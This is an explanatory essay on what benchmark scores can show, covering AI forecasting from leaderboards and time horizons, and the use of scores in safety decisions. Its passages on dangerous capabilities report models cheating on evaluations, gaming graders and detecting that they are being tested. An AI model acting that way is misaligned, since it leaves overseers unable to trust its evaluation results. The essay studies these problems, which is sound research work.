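Byrne and colleagues used only prices from a chip's first year, partly in case Intel was giving large customers growing discounts on older chips. Flamm looked for signs of this in retail prices and found that their relationship to Intel's list prices didn't change after 2006. But his retail data end in 2010, just as the gap between the indexes became widest, and they can't reveal private deals with large computer makers.

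Flamm's index also has a weakness, because it gives each generation of chip design its own price level. If a new design offers much more speed for the same price, the improvement can be treated as a feature of the design, and the index hardly falls. This may be why his results stay so close to those of an index that tracks only unchanged chips. That index fell by 2.3% a year over the same period.

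For a forecaster, the gap is smaller than it looks. In the SPEC regressions for 2009 to 2013, b was about 2.6, which means that a chip with a 10% higher score cost about 28% more. Buyers paid a steep premium for speed, so a large fall in the price of a given speed goes with a much smaller gain in speed at a given price. Setting the change in price to zero in the regression gives

change in ln(SPEC score) = −d / b

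This gain averages about 23% a year over the four years. A price fall of 42% would suggest a gain of 72%, but only for someone who keeps buying chips of the same speed and is content to buy more of them. The 23% is close to Flamm's estimates of growth in SPEC scores between 2005 and 2016, which are 17% a year for integer programs and 25% for floating-point programs.

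## Forecasting AI ability from leaderboards

Forecasts of computing power can rely on peak speeds and prices. AI ability has no such engineering figure, so people who forecast it usually start from a leaderboard. They plot the best score against time, extend the line and read off when AI will be able to do some kind of work. The argument has four premises:

1. A score means the same thing throughout the period.
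2. Published scores track the best systems.
3. The trend will continue.
4. The score carries over to real work.

All four are approximations, and a forecast can still be roughly right if each is slightly off. But a forecaster needs to know how much an error would change the predicted date.

### METR's time horizons

AI models have improved so much since 2019 that no single benchmark covers the whole range. Early models fail almost everything on a hard test, and recent ones pass almost everything on an easy test. METR therefore measures how long a task a model can finish, a method described by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The team collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on most of them. The shortest take about a second and the longest 30 hours. The team then ran each model about eight times on each task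 and fitted an S-shaped curve:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time people need for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. σ is the function used in the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a model has a 50% chance of success when t equals h.

The horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025, doubling every 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240). For models from 2024 alone, the doubling time was 143 days. As a check, the team applied the same method to published scores on SWE-bench Verified, where reviewers had estimated how long each repair would take a person. On that benchmark, the horizon doubled about every 70 days.

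The next table extends each trend from o3's 110 minutes. A month means 167 working hours.

| Trend | Doubling time | Horizon in February 2026 | One-month horizon reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 2019–2025 | 207 days | 5 hours | December 2028 |
| METR's tasks, 2024 models | 143 days | 8 hours | November 2027 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 70 days | 34 hours | July 2026 |

(The paper's own central estimate for the one-month horizon is mid-2029, because o3 was above the long-run trend line.)

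Much of the difference probably comes from how each benchmark measures human time. METR timed contractors who were new to the code, while the SWE-bench reviewers estimated the time for an engineer who had already spent a few hours with it. Kwa and colleagues found that these estimates were furthest below the contractors' times on the easiest tasks.

Suppose a weak model can just manage repairs that reviewers estimate at 5 minutes but that take contractors 20. A stronger model, released 286 days later, can manage repairs that take 80 minutes by either measure. By the reviewers' estimates, the horizon has grown 16-fold, doubling every 71.5 days. By the contractors' times, it has grown fourfold, doubling every 143 days. An estimated minute equals four contractor minutes on the easy tasks but one on the hard tasks, so horizons based on the estimates are not comparable between weak and strong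 models. Developers also used different harnesses for their published SWE-bench scores, and better harnesses may have made the trend steeper still.

Later results favour METR's own tasks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a horizon of about 12 hours. This is well above the 5 hours that the long-run trend predicts, but closer to that than to the 34 hours predicted from SWE-bench Verified. It implies that the horizon has doubled about every 109 days since o3. Horizons this long are hard to measure, so the 12-hour figure is rough.

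The choice of whose time to count also matters when one group takes a constant multiple of another's time, though it then affects only the forecast date. METR gave some of its own repair jobs to both contractors and the code's maintainers, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. This ratio adds 2.3 to 4.2 doublings to a forecast of when AI can do a month of an experienced maintainer's work, or 16 to 28 months at one doubling every 207 days.

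### National and open-weight comparisons

Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, reported in 2025 that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena had shrunk from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. These percentages are ratios of Arena ratings, whose zero point is arbitrary, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink them to 4.9% and 1.0%. The lead fell from about 106 points to 23, given top ratings of roughly 1,250 and 1,400 in those two months. At those margins, the best American model would have won about 65% of votes against its Chinese rival in January 2024 and 53% in February 2025. The gap narrowed, but only in what Arena's visitors preferred, and on a leaderboard where some developers had privately tested many variants.

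In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, ran its own tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. According to DeepSeek's published results, the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. The table compares V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models it appeared to match in DeepSeek's results.

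| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 92% | 97% | +5 |
| FrontierScience | 72% | 74% | +2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 91% | 90% | −1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 79% | 74% | −5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 46% | 32% | −14 |
| PortBench (translating programs) | 60% | 44% | −16 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private tasks | 63% | 46% | −17 |

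The gap was widest on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, the two tests whose questions CAISI describes as held out and uncontaminated. One would expect this if DeepSeek's training data contained public test questions or close imitations of them. Saturation explains part of the pattern, but not DeepSeek's slight lead on FrontierScience, where both models had plenty of room to improve. The kind of task may matter too, since DeepSeek also did badly on the hacking test, which draws on challenges from a university platform.

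CAISI committed to its set of tests before it saw the results, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. But it has an interest in the outcome. The White House has directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and NIST, its parent agency, says that its work should help to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". Tests chosen in advance can still favour one side. CAISI reached similar conclusions about two other Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and GLM-5.2 in July 2026. It judged that Kimi K2 Thinking was China's best model at its release and that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model anywhere, but that both were behind the leading American models.

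*How far behind are open models?*, a separate analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. A forecaster who relies on public scores would therefore underestimate the gap by about four months.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis to find, for each open-weight model, the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

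When Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. It has grown by a day every day since, and will keep growing until somebody releases a better open model. Analysts can therefore get quite different answers by choosing different days. An average over many months avoids this problem. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its Capabilities Index; its earlier estimate was three months. Mozilla calculated 4.4 months from METR's time horizons.

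| Source | Basis | Open or Chinese models' lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, citing DeepSeek's results | Tests chosen by DeepSeek, April 2026 | 2 months |
| Raschka | Progress Index, best open model, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Capabilities Index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | METR's time horizons | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
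| CAISI | Its own tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The estimates cover different models and dates, so some of the spread reflects real differences in lag. But the shortest estimate is based on tests the developer chose, and the longest are based on tests that developers could not see.

All these figures compare released models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. If closed developers typically hold a model back for three months while open developers publish at once, the true lag is three months longer than these methods can measure. This delay doesn't matter when forecasting what the public can use, but it means that published scores lag behind what the leading labs can do.

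An average over many abilities can also hide a large gap in one of them. On Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release. But it scored 32.2% on a set of hacking tests in July 2026, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). One test in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measures whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. The 95-day figure is a poor guide for someone worried about this ability.

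### Forecasts and what happened

Extending a trend line can produce implausible forecasts even when the data behind it are sound. By Mozilla's estimates, the time horizons of open models double every 3.9 months and those of closed models every 5.5. At a given time, closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2 to the power 4.4/5.5). If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. Two fitted lines are weak evidence for that forecast, particularly as Epoch AI's estimate of the lag has grown.

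Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested their method before relying on it. It has two steps. First, they fitted a straight line to the Arena ratings of the best models by release date. Then they fitted an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score:

rating = c × date + d

score = σ(e × rating + f)

If the value inside the last bracket rises by 0.2 a month, a score of 50% grows to 92% in one year and 99% in two. A steady rise in ratings therefore produces a score that climbs quickly and then levels off, as most benchmark scores do.

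The researchers tried six methods on 38 existing models, using earlier models to predict the scores of later ones. Predicting scores directly from release dates gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. Using Arena ratings as an intermediate step cut this to 9.5, and using a composite of other benchmarks instead cut it to 8.2. The researchers chose Arena because almost every leading public model has a rating there, but warned that a rating is meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool, which changes constantly.

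A February 2025 paper gives two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, one for a plain harness and one for the best harness available. The table compares these forecasts with later results.

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best harness, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% |
| Best harness passes 90% | March 2026 | April 2026 |
| Plain harness, January 2026 | 54% | 79% for a model released that February |

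Claude Opus 4.5 scored the 80.9% and still held the record in February, according to *The Four-Point Gap* (2026). The forecast was off by 6 points 11 months ahead, which is better than the method's own tests would suggest, and its date for reaching 90% was off by only about a month. But some of this success was luck, because the S-shaped curve didn't account for the benchmark's faulty tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview could get above 90% only by passing many of them. The forecast was good for the score, but it may have been less accurate for skill at repairing software.

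Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79% in CAISI's test with a simple standard agent, about 25 points above the forecast for a plain harness. The set-up was not identical to the one in the forecast, but even GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, scored 73% with it. When Pimpale and colleagues collected their data, scores depended heavily on the harness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with their plain harness and 62% with the best public one. Developers then began training models to reason at length before acting, so the models needed less help from the harness. Pimpale and colleagues had named this change as a reason their forecasts might prove too cautious.

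The best-known forecasts of this kind were also too low. MATH is a set of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. In 2021, the best model solved 6.9% of its test problems, and the researchers who made it, including Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt, wrote that if trends continued, simply enlarging models would be an impractical way to reach strong mathematical reasoning. That August, Steinhardt published predictions from paid forecasters, who expected the best model to solve 12.7% by June 2022 and just over 50% by June 2025. Google's Minerva reached 50.3% at the end of June 2022, three years early.

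Part of Minerva's score came from its harness, which generated many answers to each problem and chose the most common one. With only one answer per problem, Minerva solved 33.6%, still far more than the forecast. The forecasters had very few earlier MATH scores, and they could not have predicted by drawing a line through those scores that Google would train Minerva on a large amount of mathematical text. On the scale inside σ, they expected a rise of about 0.7 in the first year, and the actual rise was 2.6.

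The cost of running models gives another reason to be careful about extending a trend. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, combined benchmark results with old price lists and fitted

log(price of running the benchmark) = a + b × log-odds of the score + c × time

The coefficient c shows how fast the price falls for a fixed score. On tests of science and mathematics, the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Yet the cost of running the benchmarks stayed level or rose, because developers used larger models and had them reason for longer. So the rise in top scores reflects both gains in efficiency and a willingness to spend as much or more on each answer. Anyone who extrapolates from top scores is assuming that both will continue.

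Gundlach and colleagues estimate a much faster fall in price than Zhu, who found that a given quality became about 52% cheaper each year, a factor of roughly 2. Part of the difference arises because Gundlach and colleagues followed only the models with the best score for their price. When they included the rest, the yearly factor was almost half as large. For SWE-bench Verified they had just 21 prices from 19 models, too few to establish that the price had fallen at all.

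### From passing tests to merged code

A programmer's work becomes part of an open-source project only if a maintainer, one of the people in charge of the code, agrees to merge it. METR compared this standard with SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 repairs by AI models, without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had merged years earlier.

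The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human repairs, so their decisions involve some chance and their standards may have changed. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its repairs accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores were still on average 24 points below the models' scores on the automatic tests (standard error 2.7). Maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed the tests. Some of the rejected repairs were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke different parts of the program or did not fix the problem.

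METR assumed that maintainers would reject every repair that failed the tests. This may slightly understate the models' ability, since OpenAI found that some of the tests are too strict. But when maintainers looked at failed repairs for 27 problems, they found a good repair for only one.

The study gives strong evidence about the level of ability but weak evidence about the trend. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that held the record at release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference. The models also had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally get comments and try again. METR does not claim that the models could not produce acceptable work, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model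 tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

In METR's time-horizon study, Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the task. Models did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. A forecaster who accounts for messiness would then predict a later date for a given level of ability, but the same growth rate.

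Cognition, a company that sells AI coding tools, built a benchmark around whether a maintainer would merge a model's work. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a model works alone on one real problem, and hidden tests and a maintainer's checklist then decide its score. Some checklist items are "blockers", requirements that the work must meet before a maintainer would merge it. A repair that fails any blocker scores zero, and the rest get a weighted score for quality.

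One task is to write a helper function for printing warnings throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line of a long warning and printed the rest the old way. The output is the same, so the code would pass an ordinary test. But if somebody later changed the helper to send warnings elsewhere, the warning would be split between two places, which counts as a blocker on the checklist.

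A FrontierCode score is the share of repairs that pass every blocker, multiplied by the average quality of those repairs. If their average quality is 90%, a score of 45.5% means that about 51% of the repairs passed, so the score is not the share of repairs that maintainers would merge.

In October 2026, Cognition released a second version, with larger tasks and stricter checklists. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives scores on both versions:

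| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |

Cognition's own model, SWE-2, dropped from third place to fifth among these six. A month earlier, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) had advertised that it was within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 on version 1.1. Cognition made SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further, and the drop is more likely due to a weakness the two models share, exposed by the harder tasks, than to tuning for version 1.1. If the further training had only taught SWE-2 the peculiarities of version 1.1, its lead over Kimi K3 should have shrunk on version 2.0. Instead, the lead grew from 5.8 points to 6.2. SWE-2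 also led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on Terminal-Bench 4, which is not Cognition's benchmark. The altered test can't rule out that Cognition trained SWE-2 to suit its own benchmark's general style of grading, because both versions use that style.

The next model gives more reason for suspicion. Four weeks after FrontierCode 2.0 came out, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) reported that SWE-2.1 scored 41.3% on it, up from 24.1% for SWE-2 in the same comparison. The gain was not confined to Cognition's own benchmark, since SWE-2.1 improved even more on Terminal-Bench 4.1, from 24.2% to 50.0%. But Kimi K3.1 beat SWE-2.1 by nearly 10 points on Terminal-Bench 4.1 and trailed it by 21 points on FrontierCode 2.0. Of the five benchmarks in the announcement's main table, SWE-2.1 had its largest lead over Kimi K3.1 on the one that Cognition made. Cognition may have optimised for its benchmark specifically,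 or it may simply have trained for the qualities that both its customers and its benchmark reward.

Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't check the grading. A good test would be to show repairs by SWE-2.1 and Kimi K3.1 to maintainers from other projects without telling them which model wrote which, as METR did.

### Checking a trend against results outside benchmarks

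Faults in benchmarks have led people to expect too little of AI as well as too much. In 2024, o1-preview lost nearly half its score when researchers changed the numbers and variables in Putnam problems. A sceptic could reasonably have concluded that the model was relying on memory, but would have been wrong to conclude that AI was far from doing original mathematics.

In 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture. In October, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic problem in logic takes exponential time to solve. Many other results had depended on it. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the refutation came with a proof that the program Lean had checked, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days. A month later, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one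 of the most famous problems in mathematics.

These results avoid most of the faults that make benchmark scores doubtful. Contamination with the answers can't explain them, and lenient grading can't either if Lean has checked every step of the proof. Nobody designed the problems to suit a language model.

A forecaster can use such a result to choose between explanations of rising scores. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the gains on mathematics benchmarks are mostly memory and that they are mostly ability. She gives AI a 2% chance of solving a famous open problem this year if they are memory and a 40% chance if they are ability. When AI solves one, the probability that the gains were mostly memory falls to

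(0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.40) = 4.8%

The exact inputs are guesses, but any plausible ones make the memory explanation much weaker. Writing them down before she sees the result also matters, because afterwards it is easy to decide that the problem must have been less difficult than people thought.

The proofs are much weaker evidence about everyday work. A mathematician with a proof checker needs only one success and can discard the failures. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 500 attempts have a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99^500) of producing at least one correct proof. A model that is right 1% of the time is useless to a maintainer who has to read every repair. So AI can settle famous conjectures and still write code that maintainers send back.

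Announced successes are also poor evidence of a trend, because developers rarely report the problems their models failed to solve. A single proof establishes a minimum for what the best systems can do, however many failures came before it. To estimate a rate of progress, someone would need to fix a list of open problems in advance, give each new model the same budget for every problem, and publish the failures too. Models would probably solve the easiest problems first, so the number of new solutions could fall while ability kept growing, much as gains slow on an ordinary benchmark. But no model could have seen an answer before the first solution appeared, and a list that included the hardest open problems would take far longer to saturate than FrontierMath's Tier 4, which lasted 14 months.

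## Drawing conclusions about safety from benchmark scores

AI developers and governments also use benchmark scores to judge whether a model is safe. They draw at least four conclusions from these scores, and a score must meet different requirements to support each one.

| Conclusion | What the evidence has to provide |
|---|---|
| The model cannot do something dangerous | The best result anyone could get from the model, on tasks no harder than the dangerous one |
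| The model has crossed a danger threshold | A cut-off that means something, and a score precise enough to show which side the model is on |
| Models are becoming safer | A comparable series that tracks conduct or safeguards, and doesn't just rise with general ability |
| One developer's models are safer than another's | Results for both developers' models under the same conditions, on tests that favour neither |

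A model that can explain how to make a nerve agent but refuses every request for help has good safeguards and a dangerous ability. If somebody gets around the safeguards, the risk depends only on the ability.

### Can a low score show that a model is harmless?

A claim that a model can't do something dangerous usually rests on a low score and three premises:

1. The testers got the model to perform about as well as it can.
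2. The test was no harder than what an attacker needs to do.
3. Attackers won't have better tools than the testers had.

Testers often fail to get a model's best performance. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed how the harness handled memory, and a tester who had stopped at the lower score would have badly underestimated the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has cautioned that its own set-up probably slightly underestimates open-weight models. An attacker who spends several months on one goal may build a better harness than a tester who has many models to evaluate.

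Much also depends on the tasks. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 32% in the British and American hacking tests of July 2026 on ExploitBench, a benchmark of writing working attacks, or exploits. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the model achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, on none of 41 tasks. The strongest comparison models averaged 20. NIST breaks the results down by milestones towards a complete exploit, so a model can score 32% without completing one.

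Kimi K3's failure on all 41 tasks doesn't prove that it is incapable of such tasks. A model that succeeds on 7% of them would still have about a 5% chance of failing all 41 (0.93^41), so Kimi K3's true success rate could be that high. All 41 tasks also concerned V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On Moonshot's own test, which uses other software, Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on a third of the tasks. It would have been fair to conclude in July that Kimi K3 was much worse than its American rivals at attacking V8, but wrong to conclude that it couldn't write exploits.

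High scores can mislead too, especially on exams. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) consists of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security that could be relevant to weapons. A high score shows that a model can answer questions about facts an attacker might look up. But an attacker who wants to grow a pathogen also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and has to notice when an experiment has gone wrong. Better evidence would come from a trial in which novices attempt a harmless but similar laboratory task, some with the model's help and some without.

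Models can also get high scores by cheating. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, and warns that a model may seem to have completed a difficult task when it has only exploited the test. CAISI searched the logs of its own tests and found models looking up solutions and gaming the graders. Cheating on a security test is hard to interpret, because finding an unguarded way to the answer is itself a hacking skill, though perhaps not the one the testers meant to measure.

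A saturated benchmark, one that every strong model passes, can no longer be used as evidence that a model is safe, and it can't show how far a model's abilities exceed the test. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure what the model could do, so the company had it search for unknown flaws in real software and then attack them.

### Why deflated scores are more dangerous

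A buyer who picks the wrong laptop because of a faulty benchmark loses some speed or money, and the loss is similar whether the score was too high or too low. When a score misjudges a dangerous ability, the harm depends much more on the direction of the error.

Let C be the cost of restricting a harmless model, L the loss from releasing a dangerous one without safeguards, and p the probability that the model is dangerous. Releasing it has an expected loss of pL and restricting it an expected loss of (1 − p)C, so release is the better choice only if

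p < C / (C + L)

If L is 99 times as large as C, p has to be below 1%. Suppose a developer starts with a 10% suspicion that its model is dangerous and runs a test on which 90% of harmless models get a low score. Because the harness is weak, 20% of dangerous models get a low score as well. After a low score, the probability of danger is

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 2.4%

The test has cut the risk by three quarters, but the developer needs it below 1%, which would require a test that misses no more than about 8% of dangerous models. The inputs are invented, and people disagree widely about L, but a test that is good enough for choosing a product can easily be too weak for this decision.

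When a benchmark measures a dangerous ability, a score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. Contamination can inflate a score, which may lead a developer to add safeguards it didn't need. A weak harness or broken tasks can lower the score, which may lead the developer to leave out safeguards it did need. OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench for its safety policy, so it had good reason to remove the impossible tasks.

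Unlike with capability scores, the dangerous error in a score for good conduct is an overestimate, such as a test that overstates how reliably a model refuses to help with weapons. Models also often detect signs that they are being tested, which weakens evidence of good behaviour much as graphics drivers that detected 3DMark03 weakened evidence of speed.

Caution also has downsides. Restricting a model that can hack keeps it from people who defend software, and officials may learn to ignore warnings after repeated false alarms. A score that overstates a model's ability can also be directly dangerous, for example if a hospital relies on the model to find security holes that it can't find.

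The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. It also reports that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This is consistent with the burden of proof in the inequality above, since the developers added safeguards without first having to show that the models were dangerous.

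### Thresholds in law and in company policy

Few benchmarks have a natural cut-off above which a model counts as dangerous. Nobody knows, for example, whether a model becomes dangerous at 40% on ExploitBench or at 80%. A single score also can't cover every danger, so Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory assess five separately: cyber offence, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication.

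The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a category that depends on whether a model has "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and sets no equivalent threshold for benchmark scores. The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below this figure, using the seven criteria in Annex XIII. Six concern matters such as the model's size, its training data, the computation used and the number of users. The other covers benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including how many tasks it can handle without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomously it works and which tools it has access to.

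Annex XIII doesn't specify a benchmark or a passing score, so the Commission has to decide whether a model is comparable with the leading models. General benchmarks are fairly good evidence about that. They are much weaker evidence that a model could cause a particular harm, but the definition doesn't require evidence of harm. Because the standard changes as the leading models improve, the Commission would need current scores from the same version of each benchmark.

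When a high score can lead to designation, a company that hopes to avoid the extra duties would rather score low, even though a high score would help it advertise its model. It could lower its score by choosing a poor harness, which would be hard to distinguish from lack of effort. Regulators should therefore be most suspicious of low scores that developers produced themselves.

### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

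Moonshot applied its own relative threshold when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. A developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training. The model became better at writing exploits as this training increased, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced this ability to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the later reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

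Moonshot then measured the effect on an internal test. The model gets the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and the program itself with its defences switched on. It has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. Constantin (2026) gives the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The last column shows how many tasks each score would represent if the test had 21.

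| Model | Score | Tasks out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

If each of the four scores is simply the share of tasks solved, the test must have 21 tasks or a multiple of 21, at least up to about 200. If it has 21, the model solved two fewer tasks after the data was removed. Even if the two versions differed on no other task, chance would favour the same version on both tasks half the time. The drop is therefore weak evidence that removing the data had an effect, though it plausibly did. The gain over Kimi K3 is ten tasks, and chance would favour the same model on all ten only about once in 500 times.

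The difference between 90.5% and 81% matters little to an attacker. An attacker who can try three known flaws, each with an independent 81% chance of yielding an exploit, has a 99.3% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.19³). At 90.5% each, the chance would be 99.9%.

The scores clearly show that the released model is far better at writing exploits than its predecessor. The drop from 90.5% to 81% is relative to a model that Moonshot never released, so it doesn't show that the new Kimi is safer than the old one. Nor do the scores show that it can't hack. They give some support to Moonshot's narrower claim about the frontier, because DeepSeek's open model did at least as well. Moonshot also says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, but it bases this on an internal test that outsiders can't run.

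Even so, Maier is right that comparing versions of a model trained with and without the removal is rare and worthwhile. Other developers could publish the same comparison, preferably with a few hundred tasks. Outsiders have been able to test the released weights since November, but only Moonshot can test the version trained without the removal.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

To show that models are becoming safer, a benchmark has to measure something other than general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tests common safety benchmarks for this property, called discriminant validity. It defines safetywashing as presenting gains in ability as gains in safety.

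The team took scores for 26 chat models on 12 ability benchmarks, including GSM8K, and rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It then found the weighted sum of the scores that varied most from model to model, which statisticians call the first principal component:

ability of model i = w₁ × (score on benchmark 1) + … + w₁₂ × (score on benchmark 12)

This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the scores. Ren and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between ability and each safety benchmark, reversing scales where needed so that a higher score always meant a safer model. A correlation of 1 means ability and the safety benchmark rank the models in the same order, and −1 means they rank them in opposite orders.

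| Safety benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Usefulness for research on supervising very able AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
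| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with ability, so a developer could raise its scores on them just by training a larger model.

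The Brier score, which many researchers use to check whether a model's stated confidence is justified, shows how this can happen. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (0 or 1), and lower is better. For a model that always states the confidence c and is right with frequency p, it equals

(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term of the Brier score, the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, measures miscalibration. A model with 60% confidence in every answer that is right 60% of the time scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model with 99% confidence that is right 90% of the time scores 0.008 + 0.09 = 0.098. The second model is overconfident but gets the better (lower) score because it is more accurate. Across the chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.955, while a measure based only on the first term correlated at 0.20.

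Some of the paper's classifications are uncertain. With 26 models, Chatbot Arena's correlation of 0.62 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.8, and the true uncertainty is larger because many of the models are closely related. The paper treats anything below 0.40 as low, so Chatbot Arena could belong in either group.

The paper also treats WMDP as not prone to safetywashing, because its safety score falls as models improve. This is correct, but with a correlation of −0.88, WMDP ranks models in nearly the reverse order of a general exam. A worse WMDP score is therefore little evidence that a model has any special aptitude for weapons. Several of the researchers had helped make WMDP, though they had also made ETHICS, which did badly in the paper's analysis.

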